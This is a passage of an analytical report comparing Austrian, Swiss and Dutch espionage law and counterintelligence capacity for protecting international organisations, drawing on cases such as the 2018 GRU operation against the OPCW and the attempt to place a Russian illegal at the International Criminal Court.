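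The FPÖ's reference to disinformation has a basis, since the justice minister, Anna Sporrer, said on television that the bill would punish disinformation that harmed Austrian interests. But damaging Austria's reputation would not be a crime in itself. The definition explains what "detriment" means, and a prosecutor would still have to prove that the accused ran or supported a secret intelligence service. A politician who criticises the government over a data leak does neither, even if he gets his facts wrong. The explanatory notes also refer to the organised spreading of false reports with manipulative intent.

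The FPÖ's justice spokesman, Harald Stefan, has a separate objection to section 319a. Because the text does not contain the words "for a foreign power", he concludes that it is aimed at investigative journalists who look into corruption in the EU. His argument is weaker than it sounds, because section 256 does not contain those words either and a newsroom is not a secret intelligence service in any ordinary sense. Still, the government could easily add them, and doing so would probably reassure reporters whose employers are nervous about the law.

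The phrase "in any way supports" creates a more realistic danger. A journalist might receive genuine documents about a corrupt minister and suspect that the source is a Russian officer. She might publish them because they are true and important, although she knows that Moscow wants to embarrass Austria. A prosecutor could argue that she accepted the possibility of helping a secret service and that the country's reputation suffered. Her lawyer would reply that publishing a true story is journalism and that the European Convention on Human Rights protects it. She would have a good chance of winning, but the investigation might expose her other sources first.

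Similarly, an IAEA employee who blows the whistle by giving a newspaper evidence of misconduct is not helping an intelligence service, but he may be if he knows that the supposed reporter works for one.

Another bill, an amendment to the Information Security Act, handles this problem better. The bill, which a parliamentary committee dealt with on 26 November 2026, would punish the unauthorised disclosure of classified information with up to three years in prison. According to the ÖVP's *Neues Informationssicherheitsgesetz sorgt für mehr Schutz vor Spionage und Cyberangriffen* (2026), journalists may still receive, analyse and publish such information unless they incited somebody to leak it. Parliament could add a similar clause to the espionage law, which would protect the journalist with the genuine documents but not a spy who merely carries a press card, since his real work is to supply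 his intelligence service.

The FPÖ says it wants real spies to face harsh punishment, and it supported the 2021 motion for stronger laws. Schilchegger does not treat the protection of international organisations as the main problem. The government could remove much of the opposition to the bill by narrowing the definition of detriment to Austria, while keeping section 319a as it is.

### Who will enforce it, and against whom?

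Prosecutors say they do not have enough people. Anna-Maria Wukovits, vice-president of their association, expects a "massive" amount of extra work because espionage investigations often involve foreign states and take a lot of time. The judges' and prosecutors' section of the public service union had already asked for more posts in September, when it commented on the Information Security Act. In GÖD (2026), it complained that the government had again left the extra staff out of its cost estimate and mentioned the planned espionage law as a further reason to hire.

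Sporrer denies that the law needs many more staff and says that a single-digit percentage of the existing judges and prosecutors would be enough. Jörg Leichtfried, the state secretary responsible for the DSN, thinks their work will become simpler because clearer offences make it easier to judge what is punishable. He is probably right about a case like the translator's, in which prosecutors would no longer have to make an argument about Austria's vital interests. But they would also receive cases that they do not have today, and they would still need to have intercepted messages translated and persuade foreign governments to hand over evidence. If the staff come from existing departments, those departments will have fewer people for other crimes.

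Martin Kreutner, the security expert who objected to the focus on Russian antennas, warns that Austria would enter a political and diplomatic minefield if it punished spying on all the organisations in a UN city. Western services work in Vienna too. If the DSN catches somebody copying OSCE papers for a friendly government, Austrian law generally obliges prosecutors to pursue the case, and the DSN might then lose the help of a partner service whose warnings it needs.

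Sporrer answers that Austria has a duty to protect the organisations it hosts, and that hosting them does a lot for its reputation. The duty is less explicit than she suggests, since the section of the IAEA agreement on protecting the headquarters does not mention espionage. But an organisation can hardly feel safe in a city where the law forbids only some governments to spy on it. A host that wants member states to trust it has to accept the risk of an embarrassing case against a friendly service.

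Even a well-staffed prosecution service would not deter many professional intelligence officers. Paul Schliefsteiner, the Austrian intelligence researcher, told Tiroler Tageszeitung that they always run some risk of being caught, and many have diplomatic protection. He thinks disposable agents are easier to deter. If courts convict a few of them and word gets around, others may decide that a few hundred euros are not worth the risk. The historian Thomas Riegler welcomes the bill as more than a milestone for security, but he does not expect espionage to decline automatically.

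He also expects other EU countries to notice that Austria is taking espionage more seriously. That could encourage their services to share more information with the DSN, including the names of people to watch. But Russian officers may respond by becoming more discreet about their meetings, which would make them harder for the DSN to catch.

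## Do Swiss and Dutch law protect the organisations they host?

The Netherlands has already made the change that Austria is still debating. Since 15 May 2025, it has been a crime there to secretly help a foreign power in a way that endangers an international organisation. Switzerland still relies on much older offences. It is unclear whether their wording covers spying on the organisations in Geneva, and prosecutors need the government's permission to bring a case.

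### What counts as spying in Switzerland

Article 272 of the Swiss Criminal Code, on political espionage, applies to anyone who gathers political intelligence, or organises such a service, for a foreign state, party or other organisation. The spying must be to the detriment of Switzerland or "its citizens, inhabitants or organisations", according to the translation in droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937* (1937). The maximum sentence is three years in prison. In serious cases the minimum is one year, for instance if the spy incites others to acts that could threaten Switzerland's security.

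Article 272 also covers anyone who recruits people for such a service or makes its work easier. Austria's bill would introduce a recruitment offence, but Switzerland has long had one. The Bundesstrafgericht (1939), the federal criminal court, held that merely accepting an assignment was a crime under a 1935 decree known as the "informers' law". If today's courts read article 272 in the same way, the police can arrest a disposable agent before he has photographed anything.

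It is less clear whether the World Health Organization is one of Switzerland's "organisations". The German text has the same possessive as the English one, and a body that almost 200 states set up and run is not obviously Swiss. A defence lawyer would say that it is merely located in Switzerland. The prosecutor could answer that the article does not limit "organisations" to those founded under Swiss law.

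The prosecutor might do better to argue harm to an inhabitant, which is enough, than to argue about the organisation. Most officials of the Geneva organisations live in Switzerland. If a translator at the UN refugee office sells the file of a dissident who now lives in Lausanne, the dissident is an inhabitant and is plainly harmed. If the file concerns someone in a camp in Kenya, the prosecutor again has to argue about the organisation, or about harm to Switzerland's position as a host. That second argument resembles the one Austrian prosecutors have to make today.

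Two neighbouring articles cover economic espionage (273) and military espionage against Switzerland (274). The economic offence could matter for the World Intellectual Property Organization, which holds unpublished patent applications. The 1939 judgment defined business secrets broadly, as any fact of economic life that someone has a legitimate interest in keeping secret, and an unpublished invention would easily qualify. But the offence belongs to a chapter on protecting the Swiss state, and a court might hesitate to apply it if both the inventor and the buyer were foreign.

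Under Article 301, anyone who, on Swiss territory, gathers military intelligence for one foreign state against another, or who recruits for or facilitates such work, faces up to three years in prison (droit-bilingue.ch). The spying need not harm Switzerland. The decree of 1935, which the Bundesstrafgericht quoted in an early case, had treated military spying on Switzerland and on foreign states as a single offence.

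This article is useful in Geneva because many of the secrets there belong to delegations. An officer who pays for another country's instructions to its delegation at the Conference on Disarmament is probably gathering military intelligence against that country. Paying for its instructions at the World Trade Organization is not military intelligence, and it is political espionage only if the prosecutor can find a Swiss victim. The article protects an organisation's own secrets less well, because an organisation is not a foreign state. Someone who steals an inspector's notes on a missile factory could still be guilty, because the notes concern a state's weapons, but a thief who takes the organisation's plans for its next inspections has a better defence.

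### The government's permission

Swiss prosecutors need government authorisation to bring a spying case, because spying is a political offence. The Federal Council, the seven-member government, has delegated this decision to the justice ministry. The justice ministry consults the foreign ministry first if relations with another country are at stake, and it can refer a particularly important case to the full Council. Authorisation is required because political interests can outweigh the interest in prosecuting, according to the *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, the annual report of the federal prosecution office (Bundesanwaltschaft).

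The prosecutors made eight such requests in 2025. The ministry granted three and refused none. Two led to a declaratory ruling, one became moot and two were still pending at the end of the year. These figures cover all political offences, so between none and eight of the requests could have concerned spying. The absence of refusals is mildly reassuring, although prosecutors may not make requests they expect the ministry to refuse.

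In 1984, a member of parliament named Spälti said that Switzerland had recorded nearly 200 spying cases in thirty years, or between six and seven a year. This figure counts cases that came to light, not trials (Swiss National Council (1984)).

Stefan Blättler, the Swiss attorney general, has told the Neue Zürcher Zeitung that he wants to give counter-espionage more weight. He was discussing a suspected Russian agent whom the authorities had stopped some weeks before the 2024 peace conference on Ukraine. The man had reportedly tried to obtain weapons and dangerous substances in several places in Switzerland. Blättler said his office was talking about the investigation more openly than usual to signal that "you can't just walk all over us" (Swissinfo's *Swiss Attorney General to beef up counterintelligence*).

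His office's priorities for 2025 do not reflect this. They were organised crime, economic crime, terrorism, war crimes and similar international offences, and cybercrime. On the state-security unit, which handles espionage, the annual report describes bombed cash machines, attacks on train staff and the trial over the 1995 murder of an Egyptian diplomat in Geneva, but no spying case. The unit received more than 1,200 new cases that year, 925 of them routine matters such as counterfeit money. But Blättler had warned in the interview that his office's silence about a case does not mean it is doing nothing. The law also obliges the office to pursue every offence within its remit, whatever its priorities.

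The shortage of staff is a more serious constraint. The federal criminal police, who investigate for the prosecutors, have so few people that some cases start late, end early or never start. The federal audit office confirmed the shortage in July 2025, and parliament backed more posts that December. A political espionage case would compete with terrorism and mafia cases for the same investigators.

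### Two Swiss investigations

In May 2015 Swiss prosecutors opened an investigation into political espionage at the President Wilson hotel in Geneva. The hotel had hosted talks on Iran's nuclear programme a month earlier, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss halt inquiry into political espionage case*. Investigators searched the hotel, seized equipment and found spying software on many of its computers. They closed the case in November 2016 because they could not establish who was behind the spying (AFP's *Swiss probe confirms spying during Iran nuclear talks* (2016)).

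The spies were presumably interested in the delegations, not the hotel. Prosecutors still treated the attack as possible political espionage, perhaps because it hit a Swiss business's computers. The case suggests that they will read article 272 broadly when there is a Swiss victim, but no judge ruled on that reading. A broader offence would not have helped the prosecutors, because they had nobody to charge.

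In another case, after consulting the foreign ministry, the justice ministry allowed prosecutors to pursue several Russians for political espionage. Two of them had wanted to spy on the Spiez laboratory, a Swiss government institute that works on chemical and other weapons. 1815.ch's *Nach Cyberattacke auf die Welt-Anti-Doping-Agentur Wada in Lausanne* links the affair to a cyberattack on the World Anti-Doping Agency. This case doesn't settle the question about Geneva either, because the laboratory belongs to the Swiss state and the anti-doping agency is a foundation under Swiss law. Both fit the article far more easily than a UN agency does.

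### Swiss reforms concentrate on expulsion

Parliament has put more effort into expelling spies than into convicting them. In May 2024 the upper house voted 32 to 9 for a motion to "systematically expel Russian spies and other foreign spies", with the support of Viola Amherd, then the country's president (Reuters' *Swiss lawmakers back tougher action against spies, Russia targeted* (2024)). The lower house had already adopted it by 103 to 74. The motion covers spies who endanger Switzerland's security or its role as a host state and whom prosecutors cannot charge, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss lawmakers want to systematically expel foreign spies*. Unlike Article 272, it names the host role separately, and so treats spying on the organisations as Switzerland's concern even where the country's own security is not at risk.

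Switzerland's lower house has passed a revision of the intelligence law by 111 votes to 40 and sent it to the upper house. The revision would let the Federal Intelligence Service collect data from banks and put tracking devices on vehicles, according to World Radio Switzerland's *National Council backs sweeping powers for intelligence service*. These powers do not redefine the crime of spying. A 2022 draft proposed new espionage articles for the Criminal Code, but they concerned military secrets (Demokratis' *Militärstrafgesetz* (2022)). Neither proposal settles whether a UN agency counts as a Swiss organisation.

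### The Dutch offence of 2025

The older Dutch espionage law focused on state secrets. It protected the ministries in The Hague better than the international organisations there, because the OPCW's location in the Netherlands does not make its laboratory results Dutch state secrets. It also did not cover people who inform on exiles, since a dissident's home address is not a state secret. The trade publication Security Management lists this "diaspora espionage" and digital espionage among the forms the new law covers.

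The new offence is article 98d of the Dutch Criminal Code. Its text is in Staatsblad's *Wet van 21 maart 2025 tot wijziging van het Wetboek van Strafrecht* (2025), and a separate decree set the starting date (Staatsblad (2025)). A prosecutor must prove that the accused was covertly involved with a foreign power and intentionally either carried out harmful acts for that power or supplied it, directly or through others, with information, an object or data. The accused must also have known that this could endanger one of the listed interests.

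The list includes the security of the Netherlands, its allies and any organisation under international law, as well as vital infrastructure, advanced technology and the safety of individuals. The maximum sentence is eight years, or twelve if the crime causes death or serious injury or takes place in wartime. Anyone who induces another person to commit the crime faces the same penalties.

If the Austrian translator who copies inspection papers worked at the OPCW instead of the IAEA, the Dutch prosecutor would not have to show that the Netherlands was harmed, that the papers were classified or that the damage had already happened. Dutch law also protects organisations without a seat in the Netherlands, whereas the Austrian bill requires a non-EU body to have a seat in Austria. Dutch law would therefore protect an AI inspectorate from the day a treaty created it.

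But the article refers to the organisation's *security*, a narrower term than it first appears. A list of the sites that inspectors will visit next month clearly affects their work and perhaps their safety. The names of witnesses at the International Criminal Court are covered on two grounds, because the witnesses' lives may also be in danger. A draft budget or a delegation's fallback position is more doubtful, because its loss may embarrass the organisation or ruin a negotiation without making anybody less secure. The Austrian bill's looser term, "detriment", would suit such cases better.

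Because the offence requires knowledge, disposable agents could be as hard to convict as under the Austrian bill. But the words "covert involvement with a foreign power" put journalists at less risk than Austria's "in any way supports". A reporter who publishes a leaked document without a secret arrangement with a government does not commit the offence, even if the story pleases the Russian government.

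The article does not exempt friendly governments. During the debate, Dutch senators pointed out that allies also spy on each other, and members of the liberal D66 party asked whether a foreigner could be tried for acts in a third country (1848, a Dutch parliamentary database). The Act adds article 98d to the code's list of offences that Dutch courts can try even if they were committed abroad. A hacker who breaks into the OPCW's network from Moscow may therefore be committing a crime under Dutch law, but no one could arrest him until he left Russia.

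The Act also raises the maximum sentence by a third for several ordinary crimes, including computer intrusion, bribery and breach of professional secrecy, if the offender commits them for a foreign power. A three-year maximum becomes four years. Prosecutors can use these charges if they cannot prove the danger that article 98d requires. The justice minister must report to parliament by May 2028, within three years of the law's start, on how well it works.

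| | Austria | Switzerland | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is spying on a hosted organisation a crime? | No specific offence; the bill would create one | Unsettled | Yes, if it endangers the organisation's security |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years if it also harms Austria; 5 years under the bill without that condition | 3 years; at least 1 year in serious cases | 8 years; 12 in aggravated cases |
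| Must prosecutors show harm to the host? | Yes; not under the bill | Yes, or harm to its citizens, inhabitants or organisations | No |
| Who decides on prosecution? | Prosecutors | Prosecutors, with the justice ministry's authorisation | Prosecutors |
| Cases | Police officer convicted of helping Romania; former Czechoslovak diplomat acquitted | Geneva hotel inquiry closed; proceedings authorised over the Spiez laboratory | Minister to report on the law's use by May 2028 |

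### Whom a broader offence would catch

On paper, organisations hosted in the Netherlands have the best legal protection, while those in Switzerland have the most uncertain. Whether this makes their secrets safer in The Hague than in Geneva depends on who is trying to steal them.

These laws cannot be enforced against many spies. Immunity protects embassy staff, delegates and some senior officials of the organisations. Hackers who work from their own country and officers who have flown home have committed crimes, but a court can try them in person only if they travel or another country hands them over. Prosecutors cannot charge the people who infected the hotel's computers in Geneva without knowing who they are.

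Exclusion and expulsion work better for the diplomats and officials among them. The Swiss government took this view in 1984, when members of parliament asked about Soviet intelligence officers at the UN. About 6,400 foreign officials then worked for the UN and its agencies in Geneva, some 400 of them from eastern Europe. The government refused to say how many it suspected. It rejected a general cap on numbers as ineffective and preferred to exclude or expel suspects individually. The 2024 motion calls for much the same approach, which suggests that parliament was not convinced the government had followed it.

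A host state cannot expel its own citizens, such as a Dutch systems administrator at the OPCW or a Swiss secretary at the World Trade Organization. If they spy, the organisation can dismiss them, but they keep the money and whatever they remember, and colleagues who hear about it learn that the risk is small. Long-settled foreign residents are also hard to remove, as are many of the disposable agents who live locally. For all these people, a criminal conviction is the only serious sanction. The host can either try or deport an intelligence officer posing as a businessman.

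A broader offence would be useful even though, as critics usually object, the real spies have immunity. It would cover the people they recruit, whom only criminal law can reach. These sources may well outnumber the officers who recruit them, if the Swiss estimate of three to five sources for each professional handler is about right. The officers also depend on them for access, because an officer at a mission can rarely open the inspectors' files himself and needs somebody inside who can.

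The length of the prison sentence probably matters less than a clear definition of the crime, which would help prosecutors in both Switzerland and Austria. A translator deciding whether to copy a file is unlikely to compare three years with eight, and she may not expect the police to catch her.

A trial also requires evidence that the organisation may not want to release. To prove that a leak endangered the OPCW's security, a Dutch prosecutor might have to tell the judges what the leaked papers contained. The OPCW could refuse to hand them over, or agree only if the court hears that part in private. If it refuses, the prosecutor may have to settle for a charge such as bribery, which the defendant's bank statements can prove.

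## How did the Dutch services stop operations against organisations in The Hague?

The Dutch stopped the best-known operation against an organisation in The Hague without a trial. On a Friday afternoon in April 2018, they caught four Russian intelligence officers beside the OPCW, the chemical-weapons inspectorate, and put them on a plane the same day. Six months later, the defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, and the director of the military intelligence service MIVD, Onno Eichelsheim, explained how the services had done it. Their statements, in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*, are unusually detailed, but they come from the people who ran the Dutch response and decided what to keep secret.

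The OPCW was then doing forensic tests for the investigation in Salisbury, the English city where a nerve agent had poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter on 4 March. It was also looking into alleged chemical attacks in Syria, according to Radio Farda's *Russia's GRU Targeted Chemical-Weapons Watchdog, MH17 Probe, Dutch Officials Say*. Britain blamed the Salisbury attack on Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, and Russia denied any part in it. On 26 March the Dutch government announced the expulsion of two Russian intelligence staff over the poisoning, as ministers later confirmed to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The expulsions didn't stop the GRU from flying in a team from Moscow two weeks later.

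### From Schiphol to the hotel car park

The four men landed at Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, on Tuesday 10 April. They carried diplomatic passports, two of which had numbers only one digit apart, and an assistant from the Russian embassy escorted them.

On Wednesday the men hired a small Citroën until the following Monday. The MIVD noticed them the same day. Eichelsheim attributed this to the service's routine tracking of foreign states' activities, but did not explain what drew its attention to the men. His slides included a photograph of them at Schiphol on Tuesday, so either the service obtained the picture afterwards or somebody noticed them a day earlier than his account suggests.

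The MIVD still had to find out what they were after, because The Hague has dozens of embassies and international organisations and it could not have guarded every building that might have interested them. Intelligence from a partner service helped it conclude that they were scouting for a close-access operation, and it also learned what technology they were using. By Thursday it had established that the target was the OPCW. Bijleveld's letter to parliament, in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2018), says that the Dutch civilian service, the AIVD, and a British service supported the MIVD's operation.

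On Friday 13 April the men parked in the Marriott hotel's car park, which adjoins the OPCW, with the boot of the car facing the building. The boot held equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network and intercepting users' log-in details. The equipment was running when the MIVD stepped in at a quarter to five that afternoon. The men tried to disable it and destroy their phones, according to DutchNews.nl's *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018). Eichelsheim said they had not breached the OPCW's security.

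Stopping the four men on Thursday would have been safer for the OPCW, but the MIVD would have had little evidence against them. By waiting until their equipment was running, the MIVD got the equipment and good evidence of what it was for. It also put the OPCW's network at risk, and the ministry did not mention in its account whether the OPCW knew in advance.

### What the men left behind

The men had taken some precautions, using many separate phones and throwing away the rubbish from their hotel room elsewhere. But one of them, Aleksei Morenets, had kept the receipt for his taxi to the airport in Moscow, which had picked him up in a street that leads to the back entrance of a GRU barracks. Some of the phones had first connected to a network on 9 April, through the mast nearest to the same barracks. Eichelsheim said the address belonged to a GRU unit that American prosecutors had linked to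 the hacking of the Democratic Party in 2016. The team was also carrying €20,000 and $20,000 in cash, DutchNews.nl reports.

A laptop belonging to another of the men, Evgenii Serebriakov, held traces of earlier trips. He had been in Brazil during the 2016 Olympics and in Lausanne the month after, and data on the laptop suggested an intrusion there into World Anti-Doping Agency computers. In December 2017 he was in a district of Kuala Lumpur where many of the Malaysian offices investigating the downing of flight MH17 are based. A missile hit the airliner over Ukraine in 2014, and the Dutch government holds Russia responsible.

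The team planned to go to Switzerland next. The men had train tickets for 17 April and printed pictures of Russian diplomatic buildings in Geneva and Bern. Serebriakov's laptop contained research on the Spiez laboratory, the OPCW-accredited institute that features in the Swiss espionage proceedings. By catching the team in The Hague, the Dutch probably prevented an operation in Switzerland a few days later.

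The MIVD found nearly all of this after it had stopped the men, so the receipt and the laptop do not explain how it detected them. Both were valuable mainly because they exposed older operations that other governments could then investigate.

### Why the four men went home

Many people in the Netherlands asked why the MIVD had let the men go. Hijzen, an intelligence scholar quoted by Leiden University (2018), pointed out that espionage is a crime and that you have to catch the spy in the act, which the MIVD had done. His colleague Abels recalled that in earlier cases the authorities had sent such people away "neatly and quietly".

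The diplomatic passports are only part of the answer, because immunity normally depends on accreditation and the ministry's account describes the four as travellers from Moscow, not as members of the embassy. But Russia could still have claimed immunity for them, and a Dutch court would have had to rule on the claim while the four Russian officers were in custody and Dutch diplomats in Moscow were exposed to retaliation.

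A trial would also have raised other problems. The Dutch espionage offence of the time centred on state secrets, so prosecutors would probably have had to rely on computer crime charges. The defence would have asked how the MIVD found the men, and part of the answer involved British intelligence. By expelling the men immediately, the Dutch protected the OPCW, kept the equipment and avoided explaining their methods.

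In the debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Spionage door Rusland*, Hanneke Bruins Slot, a Christian Democrat member of parliament, asked why the government had not considered arresting the men, prosecuting them or extraditing them to the United States. Eichelsheim's answer at the press conference had given her the impression that the services could work effectively only by acting as they had, and she wondered whether they lacked powers they needed.

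The men later faced charges, but not in the Netherlands. On 6 August 2018 the US Department of Justice asked Dutch prosecutors for legal assistance. The prosecutors supplied information based on an official report by the MIVD, which named all four men and described what they had done. They also opened their own inquiry. An official report lets an intelligence service share its conclusions without revealing its sources.

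### Why the Dutch published the case

The government kept quiet for almost six months. Bijleveld said it spoke on 4 October because the Americans were going to announce their charges that afternoon and the details would have come out anyway. She also wanted to make it harder for the four to work abroad again and to warn the GRU to stop. The Dutch Ministry of Defence released 35 pages of slides, *GRU close access cyber operation against OPCW* (2018), and the foreign ministry summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires.

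Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, dismissed the allegations as "big fantasies", and the ministry complained of a growing Western "spy mania". Neither remark explains the antenna or the taxi receipt. No court had tested the Dutch evidence when the government published it. But the evidence was much more specific than most public accusations of spying, and outsiders could check some of it, such as the addresses in Moscow.

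The foreign minister, Stef Blok, told parliament that Russia had responded to the publication only by summoning the Dutch ambassador. If so, the Netherlands suffered less retaliation than Austria, which usually loses a diplomat for each one it expels. But Bijleveld had refused earlier in the same debate to discuss Russian repercussions in public, so Blok may have meant only the visible ones.

### The intern with a Brazilian passport

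The GRU tried a much slower method at the International Criminal Court (ICC). In April 2022, a man who called himself Viktor Muller Ferreira, a 33-year-old Brazilian, flew to the Netherlands to start an internship at the court. According to the AIVD (2022), he was really Sergey Cherkasov, a 36-year-old GRU officer. Officers like him, known as illegals, live under a false nationality and hide every connection with Russia. *Russian Spy Tried To Penetrate War Crimes Court, Say Dutch* (Kemp, 2022) reports that he had spent about twelve years building his cover.

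The ICC was investigating possible Russian war crimes in Ukraine and in the 2008 war in Georgia. As an intern, Cherkasov would have had access to its building and computer systems. The AIVD believed he could have collected information, looked for people to recruit and perhaps influenced criminal proceedings.

The AIVD's director, Erik Akerboom, said the ICC had already accepted him as an intern, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch uncover Russian spy, trying to work for the International Criminal Court* (2022). The host state therefore caught a spy whom the court's own checks had missed. An organisation can check a degree certificate or a reference, but it can hardly discover that an applicant with convincing Brazilian papers is a Russian intelligence officer unless an intelligence service tells it.

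The AIVD sent an official report to the immigration service, which refused him entry as a threat to national security. He went back to Brazil on the first flight out, and police there arrested him. Because he was posing as a private foreigner, the Dutch did not have to consult an embassy or consider immunity. The border was also the best place to stop him, because the inviolability of the ICC's premises would have kept Dutch officers from watching what he did at work.

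The AIVD has not said how it recognised him, but it published a document describing his cover identity so that others would know what to look for.

### Teenagers with a Wi-Fi scanner

GRU officers scouted the OPCW in 2018. In 2025 a hacker group with links to the Russian government appears to have paid Dutch schoolboys to do similar work. Police arrested two 17-year-olds on 22 September and questioned a third. Prosecutors confirmed on 17 October that one of the three had been in contact with the group and was suspected of telling the other two to map wireless networks in The Hague, according to DutchNews.nl's *Three teenagers investigated for suspected spying for Russia* (2025).

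It is less certain what the two teenagers were scouting. One boy's father told De Telegraaf that his son was accused of carrying a device that detects wireless networks past Europol, Eurojust and the Canadian embassy in August, according to DutchNews.nl's *Two Dutch teens arrested for spying, possibly for Russia* (2025). The prosecutors' statement gives the location only as The Hague. The Moscow Times' *Netherlands Detains 2 Teens on Suspicion of Spying for Pro-Russia Hackers* (2025) reports that Eurojust hosts the joint team investigating alleged Russian war crimes in Ukraine, which would make it a plausible target.

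De Telegraaf also reported that the hackers had put pressure on one boy because they knew his address. Prosecutors had found no sign of this. They said the motive was money, as the boy with the Russian contact passed on the data for a fee (Infosecurity Magazine's *Teen Tied to Russian Hackers in Dutch Cyber Espionage Probe*). A teenager who is being paid has no reason to go to the police for protection, as a threatened one might.

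The MIVD again provided the tip-off, this time in an official report that led to a police investigation. A new police unit for countering foreign espionage made the arrests, according to Hvylya's *Two Dutch teenagers allegedly map sensitive sites in The Hague*, which relies on a Politico interview. NL Times' *No evidence that Russia pressured Dutch teens suspected of espionage, Prosecutor says* reports that prosecutors suspect the boys of "providing services to a foreign power". The wording fits the offence that took effect that May, so the case may become one of its first tests. The three are still only suspects, and a court held at least one hearing behind closed doors because of their age.

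The arrests were a success for the police, but they came after the data had gone to the client. Prosecutors say the data could help with digital espionage and cyberattacks. If the father's account is right, at least three weeks passed between the walk and the arrests. The hackers lost three helpers but could replace them by posting another message on Telegram.

### The intrusion at the International Criminal Court

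Nobody stopped intruders from getting into the ICC's computer systems in 2023. The court detected them around 15 September and announced the incident on 19 September, according to CCDCOE's cyber law database entry *ICC data breach (2023)*. The court's own monitoring system raised the alarm. The court had to disconnect its systems from the internet and spent weeks recovering, SecurityWeek reports.

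In its statement of 20 October, the ICC (2023) described a "targeted and sophisticated attack with the objective of espionage". It could not confirm who was responsible. It promised to contact anyone whose data turned out to be compromised and was preparing for possible risks to victims and witnesses. The Netherlands helped with the response and opened a criminal investigation, but the statement mentions no Dutch warning before the attack.

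The ICC did not name the attacker, and the method is not public. Russia is a plausible suspect because it had sent an officer to the same court the year before, but the ICC had other enemies. If the intruders worked from abroad, the Dutch services had no arrivals to notice at Schiphol and no car to watch, which had made the 2018 team vulnerable. Detection then depends much more on the organisation's own monitoring and on whether a friendly service happens to see the attack at its source.

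In June 2025 the ICC detected another "sophisticated, and targeted" incident and said it had quickly contained it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Latest cyber-attack ‘contained’, says ICC* (2025).

### What made the difference

These cases differ most clearly in their timing. The Dutch identified Cherkasov before he could start work and found the GRU team with about two days to spare. The MIVD's tip about the teenagers led to arrests only after the data had gone, and in 2023 the first known warning came when the intruders were already inside.

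A service can act on a warning only if it has enough staff available. In 2018 the MIVD had only hours to find enough people to follow four trained officers who were trying to avoid surveillance, and it presumably had to take them off other targets. Stopping Cherkasov required far fewer people, because the Dutch knew which flight he was on and an immigration officer could refuse him entry.

The authorities also had a suitable legal power each time, so they could send the four officers home, turn the supposed Brazilian back at the border and arrest the boys. The intelligence services had to be willing to share what they knew with immigration officials or prosecutors, who could then act on it openly.

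Britain's help in 2018 depended on trust that the Dutch would use the intelligence quickly and not expose its source. Britain also had a strong interest of its own, because the OPCW was working on the Salisbury poison. A host might get less help protecting an organisation that its partners care less about or are spying on themselves. Sadet Karabulut, a Socialist member of parliament, raised American spying on the UN and the IAEA in the 2018 debate. Blok replied that the Netherlands objects in unmistakable terms when it finds an ally spying on its soil, but he gave no example.

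### Why the public hears mostly about successes

These cases show that the Dutch services can stop a serious operation, but not how often they do, because successes are more likely to become public than failures. A service that misses a spy may not know that anything happened, and even if it finds out later, both the service and the organisation have reasons to keep quiet.

The effect can be large. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that foreign services mount 100 operations and the host stops 20. The host announces half of those it stopped, and one in twenty of the 80 successful operations becomes public. People then know of ten stopped operations and four successful ones, so the host appears to have stopped 71 per cent when it stopped 20 per cent. Any host will look better than it is if its successes are more likely to become public than its failures.

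One Dutch failure surfaced late. CFR's *Targeting of Dutch police in the investigation of flight MH17 shootdown*, an entry in an American think tank's database of cyber operations, dates a Russian-linked intrusion into the Dutch police to 2017 and the first report of it to June 2021. In October 2018, Bijleveld assured parliament that the organisations involved in the MH17 investigation knew of the digital threat and had taken appropriate measures. She may not have known about the intrusion, or she may have been unable to mention it. The public learned of the success at the OPCW nearly three years before it learned of the police intrusion.

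The spies in the published cases are also unlikely to be typical. Investigators could tie the 2018 team firmly to the GRU partly because one man had kept a receipt and another carried a laptop with traces of old operations. A team that carried neither would have been harder to identify, and its case might never have been made public.

Successes can also stay secret. Blok told parliament that the government decides case by case whether to expose an operation, and that it is sometimes better to mention the activity only in general terms in an annual report. On the day of that debate, Britain and the United States accused China of a hacking campaign, and Bruins Slot asked whether it had also hit the Netherlands. Blok refused to answer, saying the Chinese would be listening with great interest. A host that announces few successes may therefore be failing to catch spies, or it may prefer not to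 tell them what it knows.

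## How capable are the three hosts' counterintelligence services?

Known successes do not show how many spies a service misses, so the Dutch record in The Hague is only one measure of capacity. Outsiders can roughly check four others: a service's staff and budget, its legal powers to intercept and search, the trust of foreign partner services, and whether spies have worked inside it. These depend on each other, because even a large surveillance team may follow the wrong diplomat if it has no tips or intercepted messages, and partners stop sending tips to a service that leaks.

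### Staff and budgets

The Dutch services are much larger than the Swiss one. Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service (FIS) had about 450 people in 2023. In the Netherlands, the civilian AIVD has roughly 2,000 and the military MIVD roughly 1,000. The Netherlands has twice as many inhabitants as Switzerland, so it has about three times as many intelligence staff per head. All three services also deal with terrorism and events abroad, and only some of their staff look for spies. The Swiss cantonal police help the FIS, which narrows the gap a little.

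Austria is harder to compare because the DSN, its domestic security service, reports its staff numbers to a parliamentary subcommittee, and Rechnungshof Österreich, the Court of Audit, published only percentages. The number of counter-espionage staff was 133 per cent of its January 2017 level in January 2019, 111 per cent in January 2022 and 207 per cent in January 2025. In January 2022, a month after the DSN replaced the discredited BVT, the interior ministry had created many new posts but filled only 57 per cent of them. Three years later it had filled 88 per cent, and counter-espionage made up 16 per cent of the DSN's staff.

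Spending on the service more than tripled between 2017 and 2024. Part of the increase went on rent and computers, but staff costs rose by 183 per cent. Overtime payments almost quadrupled, which the DSN attributed to growing threats and too few people. It had asked for more posts to gather and analyse information and to investigate suspects, but by early 2025 the ministry had not fully met the request. Austria's military counterintelligence office, the Abwehramt, more than doubled its counter-espionage staff in 2022, partly by moving people from other work.

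At the end of 2024 the DSN had almost twice as many employees as it had taken over from the BVT three years earlier, so even if nobody had left, nearly half would have had less than three years' experience there. The DSN's independent oversight commission still saw staff turnover in 2025, and called for departing managers to be replaced more quickly and for an end to the rebuilding that began in 2021 (Unabhängige Kontrollkommission Verfassungsschutz, *Bericht gemäß § 17d Abs. 5 SNG über die Tätigkeit und Aufgabenwahrnehmung*, 2026).

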